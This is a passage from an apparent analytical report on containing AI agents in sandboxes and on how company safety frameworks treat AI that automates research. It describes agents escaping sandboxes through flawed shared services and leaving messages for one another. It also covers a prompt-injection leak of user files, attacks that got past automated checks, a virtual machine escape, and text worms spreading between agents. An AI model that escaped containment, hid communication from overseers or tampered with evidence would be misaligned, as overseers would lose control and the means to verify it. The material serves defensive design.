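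| Memory that outlasts a run | Agent keeps its files and notes | Staff or software check what carries over | Everything wiped |
| Contact between agents | Free exchange | Fixed formats, through one channel that staff can read | None |
| Computing and time | No set limit | Limits on each run | Limits on each run and on the whole project |
| Halting | Whoever started a run can stop it | Staff can stop every run and revoke its credentials from outside | Runs also stop automatically at preset limits |

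### Isolation of the code

Programs obtain files, memory and network connections by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under process limits, the agent's code runs as an ordinary program and the kernel refuses some of its requests. A container also gives the code its own view of the files and the network. But containers on one machine normally share a kernel, so one flaw in it can expose them all. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes control of that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware. If the agent runs on separate hardware, only the network can connect it to anything else.

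*Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes uses of sandboxes that predate AI agents, such as running games by unknown developers, downloads from dubious sites and suspected malware. Agents are harder to plan for because testers can't easily predict which tools an agent will need or how well it will use them. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes open-source tools that the institute built for sandboxing agents. Testers can start with ordinary containers, move to a system that manages many containers for more complex settings, and use virtual machines for high-risk tests.

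AISI grades isolation on three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation protects the host machine, and network isolation limits contact with outside systems. A test might need strict settings on one axis and light ones on another, so AISI leaves the choice to the technical lead and the senior person responsible for each test.

In AISI's design, the model runs outside the sandbox, and Inspect, the institute's testing software, runs the model's commands inside it. Testers can therefore change the sandbox without rebuilding the rest of the system. AISI acknowledges that a future agent might use the sandbox to attack the software that controls it.

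### What an agent can reach

The strength of a list of approved addresses depends on what an agent can do at each one. In August 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked Claude Fable 5 to try out some sandboxing software, which would not run in the agent's own environment. The agent had access to a project on GitHub, a site that stores code and can also run automated tests, so it used GitHub's computers instead. Willison considered this a creative solution, and it did no harm. But anyone who had approved GitHub for storing code had also given the agent more computers on which to run it.

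The leak from Claude Cowork had the same cause. The product must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the approved list. Those servers also accept file uploads to any customer's account. A malicious document led Claude to send a user's files to someone else's account, and the egress filter let them through. Anthropic now lets a request through only if it carries that session's token. An approved list should therefore specify the permitted operations and accounts as well as the addresses.

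Developers can keep credentials out of the sandbox and still let an agent use them. In one commercial product that Willison describes, code in the sandbox has only a placeholder, and a program outside replaces it with the real key when a request goes to an approved address. The agent can't copy the key or use it anywhere else, but it can still misuse the key's permissions at that address, so developers also have to choose a key with few permissions.

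Shared services are convenient because hundreds of runs can use one store of software or data. But if agents can write to the store, they can use it to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did. Read-only access should prevent this unless a flaw in the service lets agents write anyway. Giving each run its own copy takes more storage and preparation but leaves agents no shared store to communicate through.

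### What carries over between runs, and what stops them

An agent that keeps notes can resume a long project, but it also keeps any mistake or malicious instruction in them. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in an agent's memory, project files or saved state takes effect again each time the agent starts. Wiping the sandbox after a run removes that risk there, but leaves any accounts or files the agent created elsewhere. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* points out that reusing an environment does not reset it, so developers who do this to save time should check that it is clean.

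Contact between agents can improve safety. One agent can read untrusted web pages and pass on only structured facts, so that a more powerful agent never sees the original text. Anthropic warns that if the second agent trusts the first more than it would trust a web page, a malicious instruction that gets past the first agent becomes more persuasive.

Limits on computing and time reduce the number of things an agent can try and the damage it can do. They need to apply to the whole project as well as to each run, because a thousand one-hour runs that share notes can accomplish more than one long run. The controls for halting a run have to be outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't interfere with them. Halting a run has limited effect on anything the agent has already started elsewhere, so staff need to be able to revoke its credentials at the same time.

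### Anthropic's three product designs

Anthropic's three main agent products use different grades of isolation, which the company described in May 2026. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that handles most of the code's requests itself so that few reach the real kernel. The agent has no access to the user's computer, and its files disappear after the session.

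Claude Code runs on a programmer's own machine and needs the programmer's files. Because users were approving about 93% of its permission requests, Anthropic added a sandbox based on process limits. The agent can read files and change those in its working folder, but by default it has no network access. It rarely needs permission within those limits, and requests fell by 84%. Users could then give each remaining request more attention, but Anthropic did not report whether they judged those requests better.

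Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a computer command is safe. It therefore uses a full virtual machine with access only to folders the user selects, and the user can make a folder read-only or prevent the agent from deleting files. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that directs the agent out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside, which is close to AISI's arrangement. Anthropic judged that this change reduced security only slightly.

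Anthropic concluded from these products that isolation should be stronger where the user is less able to oversee the agent. By that rule, a research agent that works overnight needs strong isolation even if its users are expert programmers, because none of them is watching it.

The virtual machine in Claude Cowork also hid the agent from companies' security software. A tier that requires virtual machines should therefore require them to send out their own records. Otherwise, moving to a higher tier could leave staff knowing less about what the agent does.

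Anthropic also found that widely used components held up better than those it built itself. The hypervisors and gVisor had survived years of skilled attacks, whereas the filter that let files leave Claude Cowork was Anthropic's own. A research group that builds a custom service to connect its sandboxes should expect that service to be the weakest part.

### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

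Developers often combine several measures so that one can fail without a breach. How much this helps depends on whether the measures fail for different reasons. Suppose three measures each fail in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one in a million runs (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables all three. This is a common-cause failure, and it happens in 5% of 1% of runs, or one in 2,000. The three layers together are then about 500 times less reliable than the first calculation suggested. More generally, if each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, and a share *b* of those failures has a common cause, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

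***bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ**

Extra layers reduce only the second term, which is already tiny with three.

| Layers, each failing in 1% of runs | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two | 5% | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Three | 5% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Ten | 5% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Three | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |

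If each layer fails in 1% of runs, two fully independent layers fail together one-fifth as often as ten layers that share a common cause for 5% of their failures. Independence therefore matters more than the number of layers. Improving each layer still helps. If each failed in only 0.1% of runs and the common share stayed at 5%, three layers would all fail together about once in 20,000 runs.

The percentages are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for AI sandboxes. But shared causes of failure are easy to find. Several containers may depend on one kernel, or one administrator's password may control every barrier. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one misunderstanding left the network open and put a false statement in the prompt that made the model less cautious.

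Barriers of different kinds share fewer flaws. *deepy's shortform*, by a pseudonymous forum writer, argues that an agent would find it much harder to escape both gVisor and a hypervisor than to find a flaw in a single connecting service. A second sandbox of the same make would add much less, because it would have the same flaws as the first.

Layers can also interfere with each other. Willison describes an attack by security researcher Johann Rehberger that got harmful code past Claude Code's automated check on actions. Rehberger reports that it worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the check blocked Claude's command.

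### Testing the barrier

*The Sandboxing Manifesto*, an essay on a reliability engineering blog, defines a sandbox as "a falsifiable claim". It argues that a sandbox replaces trust in the agent with trust in a specification of what the agent can reach, and that this specification can be wrong. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly called for systems with "limits we can test" (Sabin, 2026, *Forget the sandbox*).

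A barrier should count towards a tier only if someone has tested it before use. Reading the settings isn't enough, because they may not have taken effect or may not cover every route. AI Engineer recommends that developers "exercise the rule, not its presence". For a sandbox meant to be offline, a developer would try to reach an outside address from inside it and confirm that the attempt fails. Someone should also trigger any time limit or halt switch on purpose. Such tests can take little effort. Willison, for example, had an AI agent examine a new sandbox for Python code and found that its time and memory limits appeared to work as advertised.

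The test has to cover the whole run, including the start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code from an untrusted folder run before the user had agreed to trust it. Staff also need to repeat the test after any change to the software, network, credentials or connected services, because a repair or upgrade can open a route that was previously closed.

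If a boundary is open by mistake in one run out of 100, and a test beforehand catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the boundary is open in only one run out of 1,000. That gain disappears if the test repeats the mistake, for example by reading the same faulty settings file, so the person or program that tests a boundary should be independent of whoever set it up.

Mistakes of this kind matter because agents use them. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the task. Recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

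The researchers also tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and checking its actions before they ran. Measures like these cut the rate at which models reached outside by up to 96%. At best, a model that had reached outside in 30% of cases would still do so in about 1.2%, or about 120 times in 10,000 runs with a similar weakness. An agent's reports also help staff close gaps for every later run.

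### Whether any sandbox can hold a model that finds unknown flaws

A model that can discover new software flaws threatens every software barrier at once, even if the barriers are very different. In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, repeatedly broke out of a standard virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) highlighted Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain such an agent, because it offers too many places to attack, and even features that seem harmless add more.

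That finding limits what Anthropic could conclude in May from its hypervisors' good record. They had held in products that most users wanted for ordinary office work or programming, which is a much easier test than containing a specialist model that is trying to get out. Well-tested components are still a better choice than new ones. A developer can also strip a virtual machine down to the few features an experiment needs, and Trail of Bits' result for a standard machine doesn't show how well a stripped-down one would hold.

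In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, published in September, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) recalls how OpenAI's agents got online through unknown flaws in the package service. He then discusses the messages they left for one another there. Each agent was in its own sandbox, but the instructions in those messages changed what the recipients did.

In a passage that Willison quotes, Green compares this to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. A worm made of text would need an instruction that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the instruction on. Email or shared documents could replace the package service, and personal assistants belonging to different people could replace the test agents. Green notes that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though nobody had yet seen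 such a worm outside tests.

This danger exists even if every sandbox works, because the instruction travels through a channel that the agents are allowed to use. Isolating each agent better would not stop it, so a developer would have to close the channel or restrict what can pass through it. This is often practical for research agents, because a company controls all of them. It is much harder for personal assistants, which must read messages from other people to be useful.

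Many security specialists think the 2026 incidents are better evidence of careless companies than of powerful models. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way if it had suitable tools. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, develop this into a more careful reply. They argue that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that spending more on controlling agents would probably do more good than spending more on training them to behave well. But they expect control to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in new research, turn existing methods into usable tools, and change how they operate so that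 staff use those tools. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

The reply is convincing about past incidents. One shared service with internet access gave OpenAI's agents both a target and a meeting place, and a more careful design would have provided neither. The reply is less convincing as a forecast, because the virtual machine that failed in August was a standard precaution that many groups would have considered strong.

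AI might also help defenders by finding and repairing flaws before an agent can use them. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) gives two reasons why this won't make software flawless. First, no specification fully captures what people want a program to do, so a program mathematically proven to meet its specification can still contain errors. Second, modern programs depend on systems run by other organisations, whose code nobody can examine as a whole. Both problems shrink when a system is small and has few connections, so a sandbox with one simple job is more realistic to verify than a research cluster with hundreds of services.

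Having no network connection is the most reliable barrier against unknown flaws, because no software flaw can send data over a network that isn't there. Staff still have to bring data in and take results out, and code written by the agent may be dangerous when someone runs it elsewhere. But they can inspect a few transfers much more closely than constant traffic.

Most research can't work that way, and strong barriers reduce the chance of escape without removing it. If a model had a 10% chance per run of defeating each of two independent barriers, it would get through both in 1% of runs. A tier for such models therefore has to limit the damage an agent could do after escaping, by keeping powerful credentials and important systems out of reach of both the sandbox and the machines around it.

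## What company safety frameworks require when AI can automate research

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish a safety framework, a policy that lists levels of AI ability, called capability thresholds, and the stronger safeguards each one calls for. All except Meta have set a research threshold, for AI that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. A company that reaches this threshold mostly has to protect its model weights, monitor its own systems and argue in writing that the risk is acceptable. The policies seldom specify how strongly it must contain its experiments. Anthropic's policy is the oldest of the four and began with an idea borrowed from biology. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold.

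### The first AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels as its models approached them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

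The first version divided safeguards into deployment measures and containment measures. Containment measures covered the risks of merely possessing a dangerous model, including the risk that it might escape during internal use. Most of an ASL's specific requirements, however, covered theft of the weights. Fewer covered how to handle the model safely during use, which is what a biosafety level specifies for a pathogen in the lab.

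The levels were also ambiguous, because "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the safeguards around it, as if one number described both a microbe's risk group and the laboratory's biosafety level. A similar ambiguity had led WHO to abandon its own numbering in 2020.

### Separating the model from its safeguards

Version 2.0, in October 2024, removed this ambiguity. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an ASL from then on meant only a group of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Anthropic also made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive by specifying the level of protection required but not how to achieve it.

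Anthropic had struggled to follow some of its own precise rules. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area had not been designed to show that a model was a safe distance below the danger threshold. The policy's first version had defined a safe distance as a sixfold margin for further scaling, but Anthropic found that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

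The first version of Anthropic's policy treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, as a reason to move to ASL-3. Anthropic later decided that the abilities it had originally described didn't justify those safeguards, so Version 2.0 made autonomous replication a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation without automatically requiring ASL-3. Version 2.0 also added Anthropic's first threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

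In March 2025, version 2.1 split that research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The higher one required a dramatic increase in how fast AI systems improved. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to apply ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

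ASL-3 security was poorly suited to this threshold, as Anthropic acknowledged two months later. When it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 had to stop, it reasoned that the danger at AI R&D-4 was that an AI system might sabotage the company from inside, which generally did not depend on stolen weights. The security plans it had published in October 2024 listed 17 kinds of measures, including hardware keys, fake weights to lure intruders and sweeps for listening devices. Some, such as giving research tools no direct access to weights, would also restrict an AI agent, but none was written for that purpose.

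By early 2026 Anthropic could no longer apply the lower threshold with confidence. On February 10 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for the model, regardless of whether the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

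### From lists of safeguards to safety arguments

In Version 3.0 of its framework, dated February 24, 2026, Anthropic stopped defining required controls for future levels of ability because it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid". It still uses "ASL-3" for safeguards it has in place. For more capable models, it now describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make, which is a written, evidence-based case that a system's risk is acceptable.

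The new version also dropped the pledge to pause. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member describes the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

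WHO had also given up fixed levels, but it kept firm requirements for routine work and maximum containment. Anthropic kept its lists for present models but dropped them for more dangerous future models, on the grounds that nobody yet knew which controls those models would need.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates such an argument. Its analysis of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, rests on eight claims. Some concern the models themselves, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Two others concern what would happen if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. Anthropic thinks severe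 misalignment of the second kind is very unlikely, but it is least confident in its safeguards in that case, where containment would matter most.

### The test of doubled progress

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, has one research threshold, which Anthropic can meet in either of two ways. One is to have models that could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

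- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That rate is also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
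- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together make a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company would have to achieve that in one year to double its rate.

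If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year (81 ÷ 3) to meet this threshold, a gain that would normally take three years. Researchers could therefore become twice as productive without coming close to it. Version 3.0 could be read as setting the threshold by productivity, but Anthropic ruled out that reading in April.

The July revision also clarified that the threshold requires progress to speed up relative to its earlier pace. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half that pace without AI, because good ideas had become harder to find, and that research agents restored it. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the agents, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as met. It wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up further improvements to AI, and a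 steady pace might not lead to that. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The test is a poor guide to how much containment an agent needs. A company could let agents run most of its experiments, with powerful credentials on its main computing cluster, and remain below the threshold because progress had sped up by only 50%. Those agents could do just as much damage as they could if the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic says that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but version 3.4 contains none for research.

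A separate threshold is more relevant to containment. It covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive. This definition includes access, as the definition of a containment tier should. At that threshold, however, Anthropic plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the overall risk in its reports.

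### What Anthropic plans to do at the threshold

At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, including its AI systems. It calls this state "eyes on everything". Its other plans are to test systematically how Claude tends to behave, improve internal testing of the filters on its products, and publish risk reports with outside review.

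For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument on three points:

- Users and thieves, including those backed by powerful states, would not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights.
- Employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, could not misuse the models to cause catastrophic harm.
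- The models themselves have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

The third argument would probably rely on some mix of dividing up internal systems, restricting what models can do, reviewing code, monitoring behavior and showing that models have no tendency to deceive. The first two measures are forms of containment. But Anthropic doesn't specify which experiments need a virtual machine, when an agent may use the internet or which credentials it may hold, so two developers could both claim to have restricted their models even if one ran its agents on an isolated network and the other gave them a filtered internet connection.

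Anthropic warns that by this stage, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be good at hiding or distorting facts. Developers should therefore consider whether a model has tampered with key evidence. A network that blocks an agent's traffic is useful here because staff can test the block without relying on what the agent reports about itself.

### Internal use and experiments before release

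Version 3.4 covers internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, only above a certain level of risk. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover internal models that could pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports and determines that it poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination.

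These rules govern disclosure, and they allow a model to start work before the disclosure is due. The 30 days start when the company makes its determination about the model, not when the model starts its first task. OpenAI's agents took about two months to get from their first message board to Hugging Face's servers, so a similar episode could be well advanced before the company published an analysis. Anthropic does have a process for reviewing models before internal deployment, which its August risk report covers, but version 3.4 doesn't set a minimum containment strength for passing that review.

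The requirements are less clear about experiments during training. Anthropic must explain in its reports why it believes the risks of training its models are justified, but the rules on which models to include refer to deployed ones. A model still in training may not qualify, although OpenAI's agents were already probing their surroundings at that stage. The August report includes material on sandboxes for training and evaluation, in an appendix on measures that block a model's actions.

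Version 3.4 gives that appendix some force by requiring Anthropic either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a risk report or to track and report noteworthy changes. Containment described in a risk report can therefore become a commitment even where no threshold requires it, though Anthropic may still weaken it later if it reports the change.

### How Anthropic met its threshold

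Anthropic's statements about its research threshold changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under twofold, and that the company considered a higher true figure plausible.

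METR, the independent evaluator that also investigated OpenAI's agents, read the private version. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a survey of staff provided little evidence about overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

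Successive drafts of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale show how its view changed. On November 2, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. On November 9, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced that, as a company, it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

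The two statements are compatible, because one was about a single model and the other was about the company's direction. It makes sense for the policy to allow a determination based on expectation, because tests reveal faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. A company that waited for proof would choose its safeguards too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it.

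### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the question. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, and adds that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

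The main measurement combined scores from many tests into one index. According to Bot Mutiny, this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

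A doubling on METR's measure may fall short of a doubling under Anthropic's policy, which compares the actual pace with the pace expected without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace is now 2.0 times the earlier one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one, so the ratio under the policy would be about 1.7 (2.0 ÷ 1.2). This is a rough calculation from uncertain figures, and the earlier period may also have included some help from AI, which would raise the ratio. But it shows how Anthropic could look twice as fast to an outside evaluator and still need a forecast to say that it had met the threshold.

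Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that an outside group examined the evidence, but they can't judge whether it interpreted the evidence correctly.

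### What changed after the determination

Anthropic had planned to reach more of its safety goals before it met the threshold. In the May edition of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) thought its AI might automate or dramatically speed up research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have reached most of its safety goals by then. The determination that it had met the threshold came in November 2026, before that edition's target dates for "eyes on everything" (January 1, 2027) and a broad set of security improvements (July 1, 2027).

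Anthropic had finished one of the planned measures early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6 the company completed an automated system for finding ways past its filters on biological weapons. That work makes it harder for users to misuse Claude, but it doesn't restrict what a research agent can do on Anthropic's own machines.

The project closest to containment had made less progress. Anthropic was planning a mock secure research environment as part of its long-term security research, but in May it postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could do other security work. It had also considered isolated networks, but after early discussions it doubted that they were feasible inside the company within one to two years. Anthropic wanted these networks mainly to defend against skilled attackers, but they would also contain its agents.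 Its doubts are evidence that strong containment for a whole AI company would be expensive and slow to build, but not that it would be impractical for a few dangerous experiments.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the same essay, he said that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and proposed laws with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause keeps new models from the public but doesn't by itself limit how the company's researchers use them.

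Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current when it updated the policy's web page on December 2. The company had said in its November 2 filing that it was considering a revision to ensure that people always remain in charge of developing its most advanced models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported.

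Anthropic has two further obligations tied to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the research threshold. It must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. When it has such a model or will soon have one, it must also delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The November determination rested on future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable and whether these obligations apply yet.

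### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other companies have revised their frameworks less often, and their wording may have changed since the editions described here. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. This second test for Critical requires a fivefold speedup, compared with the twofold speedup in Anthropic's framework.

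Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating for self-improvement required the company to meet its High security standard. A Critical rating required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework also covered agents that OpenAI used only internally, if they were a substantial advance in ability.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two research thresholds. The first applied when AI had substantially accelerated progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The second applied when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The framework called for stronger protection of model weights at both thresholds, with a higher level for full automation. The company also extended its safety reviews, which it had previously conducted before public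 release, to large-scale internal deployment of models at these thresholds.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but set no threshold for AI research. If a model posed critical risk in one of those areas, Meta was to stop development and limit access to a small number of experts, but this rule did not restrict what the model itself could access.

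| Framework | Research threshold | What reaching it triggers | Internal use | Stated strength of containment for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Fully automates entry-level AI research | ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment | Covered | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Could replace all its researchers, or doubles the rate of progress | Security projects, logs and monitoring, behavior tests, risk reports | Covered for the riskiest models | None; restrictions on models recommended to the industry |
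| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Equals a capable engineering assistant for every researcher | High standard of security | Covered for major advances | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Superhuman researcher, or five times the 2024 pace | Halt to development until safeguards exist | Covered for major advances | None; further development stops |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Doubles the rate of progress, or automates any AI research team | Stronger protection of weights and a safety review | Covered when large-scale | None |
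| Meta (February 2025) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |

OpenAI's halt on development is the strictest response in the table, since a model that nobody is developing further can't cause trouble in new training runs. It doesn't specify how to contain agents that already exist, and it would take effect only at a very high level of ability. Below that level, OpenAI's main requirement was security, which restricts an agent only where measures against theft also block the agent.

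The emphasis on weights makes sense because a thief who copied a model able to automate research could run it without any safeguards, outside the original company's sandboxes. But the breaches of 2026 did not involve theft. The agents were running where their developers had put them.

Thresholds for capabilities other than research can lead to stronger containment. For example, OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly in August 2026 because of its threshold for cyberattacks, not one for research. Developers have an obvious reason to strengthen the sandbox when an agent is good at breaking into computers. An agent that is only good at research may have wider access and run for longer, and its developer would have to look for the requirements for its experiments in separate operating rules, not in the research threshold.

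## The rules companies now apply to agent experiments

Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have written new operating rules for their experiments. These rules specify containment in much more detail than the companies' safety frameworks do. Both companies apply one set of precautions to most research and a stricter set to some of it, though neither calls these tiers. Someone therefore has to decide which experiments need the stricter set.

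### OpenAI's baseline and its stricter rules

On July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it put its entire research sandbox system under emergency rules. According to OpenAI's technical report, every sandbox had to run in a small virtual machine, and at first none could send outbound traffic. OpenAI has since moved to graded rules.

The baseline covers all research clusters. OpenAI is restricting the clusters' outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations and closing indirect routes, such as shared services and private links between networks. Independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop an agent that takes over a machine from changing the limits.

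The stricter rules cover "high-risk or untrusted" workloads (computing jobs such as training runs or evaluations). Code from the model must run in a virtual machine surrounded by two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that the boundary holds if one fails. These workloads cannot have internet access, either directly or through another system. If they need web pages, they can get stored copies from a caching service. Other research may use the same service, and even have it fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

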